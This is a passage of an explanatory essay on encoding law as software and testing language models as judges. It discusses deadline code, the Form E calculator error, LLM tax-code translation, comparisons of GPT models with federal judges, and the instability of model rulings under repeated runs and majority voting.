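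Even these two rules require interpretation, because somebody has to decide whether "holiday" includes weekends. For a judgment given a day later, the last day is Saturday, December 26. If the list contains only public holidays and this court does not treat December 26 as one, the program returns that Saturday, even though the court office is closed.

A deadline of "one month" from January 31 is ambiguous because February has no matching date, so the programmer would have to choose between the end of February and March 1. Ages raise the same problem, since a person born on February 29 has no birthday in most years. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) presents a method for finding such ambiguities automatically. The method's developers used it to fix the French housing benefits program, where three articles of law compare the claimant's age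 with a fixed number.

The third rule can go into the code too, in a way:

```
# Rule 3. A judge may extend the time for good cause.
exception to Rule 2, if a judge has granted an extension:
    deadline = date in the judge's order
```

The ranking matters because if Rules 2 and 3 were both plain exceptions to Rule 1, an extension in the Christmas case would give the program two deadlines, and it would stop with an error. A judge, not the code, decides what counts as good cause, and the program copies the date from her order.

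To remove the judge from the decision, the programmer has to replace good cause with a proxy that a computer can check, such as a hospital certificate covering the last three days of the period. This test would reject a lawyer whose office burned down on the thirtieth day and excuse one who had forgotten about the appeal long before he fell ill. The court could instead use a language model to judge whether an excuse is good enough, but there would be no coded definition to check that judgment against.

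### Proving the program and checking the law

Unlike testing, a proof can show that some things about the deadline program are true for every possible judgment date. For example, a programmer can prove that the deadline never falls on a listed holiday unless a judge has set it there.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a similar example from tax, the requirement that the tax owed is never negative. The proof uses a solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a set of logical formulas true. The solver looks for a possible taxpayer who satisfies both the tax rules and the statement that the tax is below zero. If it finds one, the coded rules have a bug. If it establishes that none can exist, the requirement holds for everyone.

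A proof of this kind shows only that the program matches its formal specification, which may itself misstate the law. A program that charged everybody nothing would meet the specification that tax is never negative. The deadline program would pass its proof even if a clerk had left Good Friday off the holiday list, or if the statute counted the 30 days from when the losing party received the judgment. To find these mistakes, someone has to read the law and the code together. If competent lawyers read the law differently, that person has to choose a reading, because a proof cannot establish which one is correct.

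Catala's layout makes this reading easier, but the proof about its compiler covers only the first check. Merigoux and colleagues call Catala programs "correct-by-construction". That seems fair for the translation into other programming languages, but the students' trouble with the planted bug suggests it is too generous for the translation from law.

### The faulty calculator in Form E

People in English divorce cases disclose their finances on Form E. The courts service offered an online version that calculated each person's net assets automatically, but for long periods the total was wrong. Family Law's *Ministry of Justice Form E error* explains that the form failed to subtract debts. Someone with £300,000 in assets and £80,000 in debts of the affected kind would have appeared to be worth £300,000 instead of £220,000.

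*Family Justice* (Vara, 2016), a statement to Parliament by the minister responsible, reports that staff reviewed 36,527 cases with a Form E from the affected periods and found a wrong total in 3,638 (10 percent). Of these, 1,403 were still live, so staff could warn the courts before the final orders. The other 2,235 were closed. Vara pointed out that a wrong total did not necessarily change the result, because Form E comes early in a case and the parties often dispute or update its figures. The ministry wrote to everyone involved in the closed cases and let them apply without a fee to have their orders changed.

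Family lawyers, rather than government officials, found the error shortly before Christmas 2015, according to Stowe Family Law's *Government apologises for online divorce errors* (2016). The ministry heard about it on December 10 and had a corrected form online four days later. The faulty formula had been online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014. Its return suggests that nobody kept a test for it. The people most likely to notice may have been using other software, since a family lawyer quoted in New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015) said that practitioners tended not to use the ministry's version. While looking for the cause, officials found another calculator fault, this one in an old version of the related Form E1. Gove, then Justice Secretary, reported it to a parliamentary committee in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*.

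This was an easy case for both checks because everyone agreed that net assets are assets minus liabilities. Had that been written as a formal requirement, a solver would have found a counterexample at once, and so would a single test with the right kind of debt. The calculator was also stable, in that it repeated the same mistake in thousands of files, and no single file looked odd.

### Language models that write the code

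Translating law into code by hand is slow. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) notes that Direct File, the US tax agency's free filing system, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build. Language models can now do much of the translation, and a solver or an ordinary program then computes the answer.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 100 invented tax cases under nine sections of the US tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguities. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the tax owed to the dollar. In one setup, the model calculated the tax from the plain text. In another, it translated both the statutes and the facts into Prolog for a solver to run. In a third, humans had already translated the statutes, and the model translated only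 the facts, with five similar cases as a guide. If the Prolog program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

| Model and setup | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain text | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, model translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, model translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5, plain text | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, model translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
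| GPT-5, model translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

Both models are now well out of date, but the results help show where the errors came from. The solver reduced wrong answers for both models, partly by returning no answer in some cases. GPT-5 got fewer cases right when it wrote the whole program than when it worked from plain text, because a third of its programs did not run. When humans had translated the statutes, GPT-5 still got nine cases wrong. The solver applies the rules mechanically, so these errors almost certainly came from how GPT-5 wrote down the facts.

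Courts may find another of the paper's results more useful. The researchers had an older model, GPT-4.1, solve each case twice, once from plain text and once by translating the facts, and accepted an answer only when the two answers matched. This method got 47 cases right and none wrong, and left 53 for a human.

Han and colleagues used newer models and had them translate the law into code once, in advance, so that every taxpayer gets the same program. The models turned US tax forms and their official instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code. The researchers ran sample returns through the code and had the model rewrite the code for any cell of a form that came out wrong. They then froze the program and tested it on returns that accountants had written separately. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38 percent of returns entirely right without code, and 66 percent when it could search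 the web. Code it wrote in one pass got 95 percent right, and the repaired code got all of them right. Other models did less well. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64 percent right with web search and 85 percent with repaired code, or 95 percent with a more conventional method of debugging.

Even a perfect score on these returns leaves part of the program untested, because they exercised only about 73 percent of its branches, the alternative paths that the code can take. A single error can also make many returns wrong. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5's repaired code got 91 percent of cells right but only 35 percent of returns, mainly because it miscalculated the refund line on every return with a refund.

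To look beyond the test returns, Han and colleagues sampled 50 cells of Opus 5.5's code and compared them with reference code. For each cell, an AI agent had to prove that the two versions always agree or find an input on which they differ. It proved that 43 agreed and found differences in the other seven. Six were errors by Opus 5.5. In the seventh, the reference code wrongly gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. The agent could show that the two programs disagreed, but the researchers had to read the instructions to see which was right.

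Translating forms instead of statutes made this easier, because the tax agency had already done most of the interpreting when it wrote instructions for ordinary taxpayers. The code therefore follows the agency's reading of the law, and the forms carry less legal authority than the statute. If a taxpayer argues in court that the instructions misstate the law, even a perfect translation of them doesn't help the judge decide whether they do.

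Researchers have tried similar designs on criminal law, where the facts are harder to establish. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025), one language model takes the prosecution's side and another the defense's, and each extracts facts and candidate statutes from the same case. A solver checks whether the facts satisfy the statutes, and another model writes the judgment. The system chose statutes and verdicts more accurately than language models alone. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a related system that codes each clause as a list of conditions, including intent, harm and causation.

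The solver can confirm that intent plus harm satisfies a clause, but it relies on a language model's reading of the case to determine intent, which is often the main dispute at trial. The final step of the 2025 system is also a weak point, because the model that writes the judgment combines the solver's result with interpretive principles and similar cases, and no solver checks the judgment.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) compared models that classified legal questions directly, models that reasoned in formal notation without a solver, and models that translated the text for a solver. Those that reasoned in formal notation without a solver were the most accurate, but they sometimes misread the formulas, added unstated assumptions, or gave plausible answers that no solver had checked. The solver accepted only what followed strictly from the formulas, and legal texts leave out much of what is needed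 to reach a conclusion. A court that wants to trace every step of a ruling may therefore have to use a solver despite its lower accuracy, and supply the missing assumptions itself.

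## Experiments that gave language models and judges the same cases

A court could give a language model the whole case file and ask for a ruling, instead of having the law and the facts translated into code for a solver. To test such rulings, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, borrowed two experiments that other scholars had designed for US federal judges. Those scholars gave each judge one of several versions of the same case to see whether the rulings changed with the law or with legally irrelevant facts.

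### The war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, adapted a real appeal. Momčilo Perišić held the highest post in the Yugoslav army, which had supported Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting those forces' crimes. Its Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that his support was "specifically directed" toward the crimes. In the experiment, 31 federal judges each decided whether to affirm a similar conviction. The decision depended on whether the law requires specific direction.

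Each judge received one of two real Appeals Chamber decisions as a precedent. One held that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports affirming the conviction, and the other held that it is necessary, which supports reversal. The case also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while Borislav Vuković ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Combining the two precedents with the two defendants produced four versions of the case, known as a 2×2 design.

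A formalist judge decides by the legal materials alone, so her rulings should change with the precedent and not with the defendant. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to policy, morality and their own reactions to the people in front of them. The 31 judges behaved as realists would expect. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but the defendant's character had a large one, and none of their written reasons mentioned it. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that 91 students from elite US law schools followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. The judges' result was probably not due to chance in a small sample, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) describes a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries in which precedent also had a barely detectable effect.

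Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading model when they began and is now long out of date. They ran each version of the appeal 25 times. The trial judgment alone was too long for GPT-4o to take in, so they had the model summarize it and the precedent first. They gave it the agreed facts, the briefs and the tribunal's statute word for word. The rates below are calculated from the differences between groups that they report.

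| Convictions affirmed (%) | Precedent supports affirming | Precedent supports reversing | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 65 | 86 | 56 | 93 |
| Students | 92 | 60 | 77 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 76 | 90 | 84 |

The groups differed most when the precedent supported affirming and the defendant was the remorseful Horvat. GPT-4o affirmed his conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40 percent of the judges did. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a formalist, like the students.

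That label seems generous, because GPT-4o still affirmed about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal. The precedent affected its rulings, but less than it affected the students'. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased toward affirming, which it could have learned from the many real appeals that end that way. In a rerun with the same random seeds (numbers meant to make the sampling repeatable), 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

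The experiment also can't show whether any of these rulings was correct. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge who found it badly reasoned could lawfully reject it. Posner and Saran add that a judge might think remorse is some evidence of what the defendant intended, which would make his character somewhat relevant. The results show which factors influenced the rulings, which is only indirect evidence of whether the rulings followed the law.

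### Attempts to prompt a realist

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. Sympathy for the defendant still had no detectable effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. They also gave it *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Lon Fuller's story in which five judges disagree about whether trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion are guilty. GPT-4o predicted that in Horvat's appeal two of the five would affirm, two would reverse and one would not decide. When Posner and Saran asked it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide for itself, it affirmed every time. When they told it to be a legal realist, it cited social and political consequences but reached the same result.

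This test was narrow, because it used only the version in which GPT-4o had always affirmed, and a realist might well affirm a war-crimes conviction too. Still, the instruction changed GPT-4o's reasons but not the outcome, which is a warning for anyone who specifies a legal objective in a prompt. Posner and Saran saw a larger effect when they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar. It responded more strongly to precedent, but its answers also began to vary with how sympathetic the defendant was. Its robustness to sympathy therefore depended partly on the role it was given in the prompt.

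Most of the other models they tested also resembled the students more than the judges. Gemini 3 Pro responded to precedent but not to sympathy, while Llama 4 Scout responded to both. GPT-4.1 tended to go against the precedent at a temperature of 0.7 and to follow it at 1.0. Posner and Saran suggest that sympathy affected some newer models because they could read the full file, while the summaries given to older models had probably lost the subtle cues. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own description of the design, in which those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o had received in full.

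### Which state's law caps the damages?

Posner and Saran's other replication in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used an ordinary car accident instead of a war-crimes appeal, which few judges ever see. The legal question also had a more definite answer. The case comes from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which Klerman and Spamann gave it to 61 federal judges.

Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law, as the file describes it, caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

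The answer depends on where Parker sues. Under Wyoming's rule, courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. Klerman and Spamann designed the case so that, under that standard, the law of the state where both friends lived at the time would apply.

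The experiment varied three things about the case, which produced eight versions (a 2×2×2 design). The court was in either Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or in Nebraska while both lived in Kansas. Details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs made either Parker or Rodgers the more sympathetic person.

In one version of the case, a sympathetic Parker sues in South Dakota over an accident in Nebraska that happened when she and her friend Rodgers both lived in Kansas. A federal court uses the choice-of-law approach of the state where it sits, so it applies South Dakota's standard, which comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. A comment in the Restatement says that if both parties live in the same state, that state is likely to have the most significant relationship when the issue is damages.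 In both South Dakota precedents in the file, the state's supreme court applied the law of the shared home state. Rodgers has since moved to South Dakota, but the court considers where he lived at the time of the accident. Kansas law therefore applies, and Parker gets $250,000. If she had sued in Wyoming over the same accident, Nebraska law would have applied and she would have received the full $750,000.

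Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the original materials in a single prompt, 25 times for each version. The table combines the versions that differ only in who is sympathetic.

| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
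| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 matched the answer key in all 200 runs, and the judges matched it in 32 of 61 decisions (52 percent). In the version worked through above, only 2 of 11 judges applied Kansas law. The 52 percent figure is somewhat unfair to the judges, because 48 of the 61 received a South Dakota version, where they did worse. If the eight versions counted equally, as they did for GPT-5, the judges' rate would be 61 percent.

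### How an average can hide a fixed preference

Posner and Saran ran the accident case on seven other models as well.

| Decision-maker | Correct (%) | More accurate under |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | No difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | No difference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | The rule |
| GPT-4o | 90 | The rule |
| o4-mini | 79 | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | The rule |
| Judges | 52 | The rule (weak evidence) |
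| Llama 4 Scout | 50 | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | The standard |

GPT-4.1 scored about as well as random guessing would, because it always applied the law of the state where the friends had lived, whatever the court's own law required. This made it right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. A South Dakota court that tested it only on local cases would have found no errors, while a Wyoming court using the same software would have got every one of these cases wrong. Because GPT-4.1's answers were consistent within each state, a test of stability would not have revealed the problem.

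The score was exactly 50 percent because the accident and the shared home are always in different states, and each is the correct answer in half of the versions. Always choosing the place of the accident would also score 50 percent, as would always choosing Kansas or always choosing Nebraska. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got every version right, which required changing their answers when the governing law changed. Their perfect scores are therefore better evidence that they followed the law than a high score on cases that all had the same correct answer would be.

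Some of the judges may have had the opposite preference to GPT-4.1's. In a summary of their study *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann note with some surprise that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to decide by where the accident happened.

### What 200 correct answers can establish

GPT-5 answered correctly in all 200 runs, but its error rate on these prompts could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, the upper bound at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the runs are independent and each has a 1.5 percent chance of error, the chance of 200 correct answers is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A higher error rate would make a perfect score even less likely. An error rate of 1.5 percent would mean about 150 wrong rulings in 10,000 files like these.

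The bound applies to the average error rate across all eight versions. Each version had only 25 runs, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 11 percent for any single version.

The 200 runs establish very little about other cases because they all concern one accident. Even if the eight versions were separate disputes drawn at random from a court's docket, eight correct results would be compatible with an error rate of up to 31 percent across the docket. The versions are far more alike than randomly drawn disputes would be, with the same friends, the same injuries and the same two candidate states. Running GPT-5 another thousand times on this file would tighten the bound on its error rate for this file but would not show how it handles a contract case.

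Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to separate judges. Posner and Saran accept this criticism, which they attribute to the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, and compare the runs to asking one person the same question many times. The 61 judges differ in training, experience and outlook, while the runs differ only by chance. The comparison is still useful to a court, which would presumably use one model for many cases. But a model with GPT-4.1's fixed preference would misapply the South Dakota standard in every courtroom that used it, whereas a judge who misreads the standard misapplies it only in her own cases.

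### The disputed half of the answer key

Posner and Saran doubt the answer key for the South Dakota versions, because they are not sure that a ruling based on the place of the accident is wrong. Klerman and Spamann argued that the state's courts had in effect turned the standard into a rule favoring the parties' shared home state. But under the Restatement that state is only "likely" to be the right one, and courts should also consider where the injury and the careless driving took place. The materials in the file allow a court to depart from the shared home state for several reasons, including its own view of which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and considered the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison.

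If the doubts about the answer key are right, GPT-5's hundred South Dakota answers show that it reached one defensible reading every time. That makes it consistent, but not necessarily better at following the law. A court could even take the unanimous answers as a sign that the law is clear and miss that the question is open.

The Wyoming rule gives a more reliable test. Judges applied it correctly in 10 of 13 decisions, or 77 percent, so GPT-5's lead is 23 percentage points, compared with 48 overall. With only 13 decisions, the judges' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to about 95 percent. GPT-5 probably applies this rule more reliably than judges working under the same conditions. The much-quoted contrast between 100 and 52 percent depends heavily on the half of the answer key that Posner and Saran doubt.

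### A finished file and fifty minutes

The judges and the models worked from a file that few trial courts have. An earlier judge had already found the facts. The experimenters wrote a brief for each side that made its best arguments, and they supplied the full text of every authority cited. Neither the judges nor the models had to decide whether a witness was lying, search for a missing precedent or notice an invented one. A system could apply the Wyoming rule correctly and still fail at these tasks, which take up much of a trial judge's work.

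The file also gave the law as it stood during the original experiment, in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap as unconstitutional. To check whether GPT-5 had learned of the change from its training data, Posner and Saran gave it the file and asked whether Kansas had a cap. It answered yes each time, which meant that newer law was not distorting the experiment's results. In a live case, the same answer could cost Parker $500,000. A court needs software that checks whether the law in the briefs is still in force, but a model did best in this experiment by accepting the law as the briefs stated it.

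Posner and Saran also checked whether GPT-5 might have learned the answers from Klerman and Spamann's published study. The model could not identify the source of the materials, and several times credited them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 was repeating the published answers but does not rule it out, since a model can learn a result from its training data without being able to name the source.

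The judges had only 50 minutes, with no clerks or colleagues to consult, and nobody's money depended on the result. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of such experiments, argues that findings plausibly carry over to real courts only when the experiment is fairly realistic and uses real judges. Klerman and Spamann's experiment does well on both criteria. The review also reports that the few direct studies of how much the law influences judges have found a "puzzlingly weak" effect. But 52 percent is a score on one timed exercise and shouldn't be read as the accuracy of the federal courts.

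No model favored the more sympathetic party in the accident case, but neither did the judges, so the details may have been too mild to sway anyone. Stronger contrasts have swayed judges in other experiments. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) examined whether judges follow the law or their feelings about the parties. According to a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges were more likely to find a jail's strip-search policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although the ruling would apply to all inmates. Language models may also be vulnerable to influences that the accident case did not vary. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that evaluated other material, such as academic papers,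 favored answers because of their position, length or appeal to authority.

Posner and Saran varied the prompt once, telling GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and that the parties' sympathetic traits had been chosen deliberately. It again made no errors. A single rewording is a weak test, since small changes in wording can alter models' answers to other legal questions.

Both studies were slow to appear by the standards of the field. Posner and Saran ran the GPT-5 experiment in 2025, the journal accepted the paper in October 2026, and newer models have since replaced both models that had perfect scores. The newer models would probably do at least as well on this file, so a replication would be more useful if it changed the dispute. Posner and Saran are working on a study of real cases, *Artificial Appellate Courts*, which was still forthcoming when the journal accepted the accident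 paper. Real cases bring back the problems that led them to use experiments. The model may have seen the published ruling in training, most disputes end without a published ruling, and nobody has fixed the correct answer in advance.

### Judges who avoid the cap

The judges departed from the answer key more often to avoid the Kansas cap than to apply it. The key called for the cap in 46 percent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 percent. Posner and Saran call this "cap aversion". The file describes Parker's injuries in gruesome detail and values them at $750,000, and the cap then takes away two thirds of the award. Klerman and Spamann's 2019 draft had already reported the unexpected finding that judges leaned toward the law that fully compensates her. Some evidence from outside the laboratory also supports this. Klerman's *Bias in Choice of Law* found some bias toward plaintiffs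 in real vehicle-accident cases, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of this kind.

The judges applied the cap less often than expected, by 17 percentage points under South Dakota's standard and by 8 under Wyoming's rule. We would expect this difference if judges avoid the cap more often when the law leaves them room to, but Posner and Saran acknowledge that the numbers are too small to confirm it.

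A legal realist can object that these rulings are examples of good judging, not errors. On this view, good judges depart from the formal law when it would produce an injustice, and the public accepts courts partly because they do. A machine that applies the cap every time would then be a worse judge despite its higher score. Posner made this argument in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Law students had been as formalistic as the AI in the war-crimes case, so he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

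In their paper on that case, Posner and Saran go further and say that GPT-4o's resemblance to students decisively contradicts the theory that it was the better judge. This doesn't seem decisive, because the experiment didn't test the main reasons not to make students judges, such as their inexperience with witnesses, settlements and unruly lawyers. Students could be worse judges overall and still be better at applying a precedent they have just read.

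The judges' explanations in the accident case also suggest that many departures were mistakes. Of the 26 judges who went against the key in South Dakota, 14 got the shared home wrong, typically because they used Rodgers's home at the time of the lawsuit instead of the accident. Of the 17 who applied Nebraska law instead of Kansas law, the key's answer, none mentioned the cap. Judges may leave out their real reasons, as they apparently did in the war-crimes case, but using the wrong date is not an obvious way to reach a just result. The realist account fits better in Wyoming, where both judges who refused to apply the cap openly relied on a public policy exception to the rule.

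GPT-4o erred in 21 of its South Dakota runs of the accident case, and 12 of those contained the same confusion about the shared home. Nebraska's lack of a cap came up in seven, though none of the judges who made the same choice had mentioned it in writing. Whatever draws people to full compensation may therefore have been present in the older model's training data, but it did not affect the decisions of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

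Much of the realist objection is about which objective to set, not whether a system pursues it. If judges are supposed to soften harsh rules, then softening them is part of the legal objective, and GPT-5's perfect score would count as a failure to pursue it. The experiment would be just as informative, but the correct answers would be different. This reasoning doesn't cover South Dakota's standard, which may itself allow a court to ask which state has the better law. A judge who avoids the cap on that ground may be doing what the law permits, so in that case the objection does concern whether a system pursues its objective.

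The reply also assumes that a court could get a realist system by asking for one, but Posner and Saran tried this with GPT-4o and failed. GPT-5 had not been asked to be a formalist, either. It was told only that it was a federal district judge and had to determine which state's law applied. Posner and Saran suspect that the formalism comes from training on judicial opinions and textbooks, which present judging as the application of rules, and from limits that developers build in. If so, GPT-5 followed the formal law in this case because its default happened to match the objective. A court with a different objective would have to test whether its instructions can override that default.

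## Contested appeals put to language models many times

The car-accident case that GPT-5 got right 200 times had a known correct answer, but when an appeal splits the judges, at least one of them thinks the other side should win. No answer to such an appeal is accepted by everyone. Researchers can still learn from these cases by asking a model the same question again to see whether its ruling changes, or by keeping the case the same and changing who argues it.

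### Five hundred split decisions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions of the US Courts of Appeals in which one judge, usually of three, had dissented. They left out short decisions, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and lawsuits based on state law, which varies between states. They then used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case to about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The model also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. They told o1 to make the two arguments equally strong and give no hint of who had won.

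Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put every question to three models, all now long out of date, 20 times at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different party from the rest.

| Model | Questions with contradictory answers | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
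| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also asked o1, which always runs at temperature 1, 50 of the questions. It gave conflicting answers to 14 of them (28 percent). o1 was probably more consistent than GPT-4o despite its higher temperature, so temperature is a poor guide to which of two models is more stable.

The percentages in the table depend on the number of runs. If a model gives the less common answer 5 percent of the time, 20 runs have a 64 percent chance of including it at least once. If it gives that answer 1 percent of the time, the chance is only 18 percent. More runs would therefore have found more unstable questions. But a question counts as unstable whether the answers split 10–10 or 19–1, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 a disproportionate number of splits were close to unanimous, so a litigant's chance of getting the less common answer from GPT-4o was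 much lower than 43 percent.

All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions. If the models' instability had been unrelated, about 11 or 12 questions would have made all three unstable by chance. This small overlap suggests that most of the instability came from the individual model and not from the difficulty of the law. If a court treated contradictory answers as a sign of unsettled law, the questions it flagged would depend mainly on which model it used.

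One of those 24 cases concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it goes no further than necessary to serve the state's interest. This test is a standard that leaves room for both answers, and the models upheld the restriction in some runs and found that it failed the test in others.

### Newer models

The final version of the study appeared in 2026, and Georgetown Law's list of Blair-Stanek's publications includes no rerun on newer models. The closest to a rerun is part of a larger experiment in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which used 15 split decisions, five of them from the set of 500. Suttle and Lillis gave the facts and the legal question, without any arguments, to 20 model set-ups, nearly all from 2025. The large models gave their most common answer in 88 to 97 percent of runs, and the small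 ones in 71 to 90 percent.

Other tests suggest that consistency depends heavily on the type of task. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a study that ran each legal task 1,000 times on four models. Among the more complex tasks, the models were consistent 97 to 100 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, but only 17 to 61 percent of the time when they applied legal principles to new facts. The study required both the reasoning and the outcome to match, so two rulings for the same party on different grounds counted as inconsistent.

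*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked more recent models for 17 judgments about each of 30 contracts, then repeated the request unchanged. GPT-6 Astra changed 4 of its 510 judgments, while GPT-5.6 Terra changed 33. Outside law, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that successive generations of GPT models made increasingly stable choices between risky options. A current model would probably contradict itself less often on the 500 appeals than GPT-4o did, but a question about what a contract says is usually easier than an appeal that divided a court.

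### Rounding errors and close calls

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only guess why answers varied at temperature 0, because the companies don't disclose how they run their models. They suggested rounding, slight hardware differences between servers, and work divided among processors in a changing order. Thinking Machines later showed that the main cause is the load on the server, which changes the order in which the server adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded.

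The order of addition matters because the computer rounds each result. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Neither calculation involves chance, and the server always produces the same outputs for exactly the same set of requests.

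A tiny numerical difference changes the text only when two possible next words are almost equally probable. A ruling of several hundred words on a balanced case is likely to contain many such near ties. This would help explain why longer analysis varies while answers to multiple-choice questions hardly change.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats producing identical outputs as a solvable engineering problem. It describes a method that slows down only the requests that need to be repeatable, so a court could make its rulings repeatable without slowing its other requests. But whoever runs the server has to install the method, so a court that rents a model through a vendor depends on the vendor for it.

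### What a majority vote adds

A court that can't get identical outputs from a model could run it several times and follow the majority. If the model favors the landlord in 70 percent of runs on a dispute and the tenant in the other 30 percent, the probability that two runs conflict is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, since either side could win the first run).

If the court takes the majority of five runs, the landlord wins when three, four or five of them favor him. Those probabilities are about 31, 36 and 17 percent, which add up to 84 percent. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent of one another. More runs strengthen the effect:

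| Runs per ruling | Landlord wins | Two such rulings conflict | Ruling is correct if the tenant should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% | 16% |
| 21 | 97% | 5% | 3% |

Taking a majority vote over many runs makes the model's more common answer come out more often, whether or not that answer is right. If the law favors the tenant, her chance of winning falls from 30 percent with a single run to 3 percent with 21, so the court's rulings become more consistent but are wrong more often.

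People who recommend voting often rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) summarizes. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. Repeated runs of one model fail the first condition on any question where the model leans toward the wrong answer. This must have happened often on the split appeals, because the models agreed with the courts only about half the time. On the 57 percent of questions where GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 20 runs, voting would hardly ever have changed the result.

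A panel of different models has a similar weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine AI judges on tasks outside law and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, pairs of models agreed with each other 70 to 79 percent of the time, so a vote among them would mostly have counted the same leanings several times.

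The vote count may be more useful to a judge than the verdict, because a 3–2 split shows that the model could easily have gone the other way. A unanimous vote gives only limited reassurance, because a model that favors one side 70 percent of the time will still return five identical answers about 17 percent of the time.

Overall figures can hide changes in individual decisions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), researchers took an AI judge that compares chatbots' answers and reran it without changing anything. Its individual outcomes changed 21.2 percent of the time, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. A court that monitored only how often landlords won would see a steady rate even if individual cases came out differently when rerun.

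### When the better advocate wins

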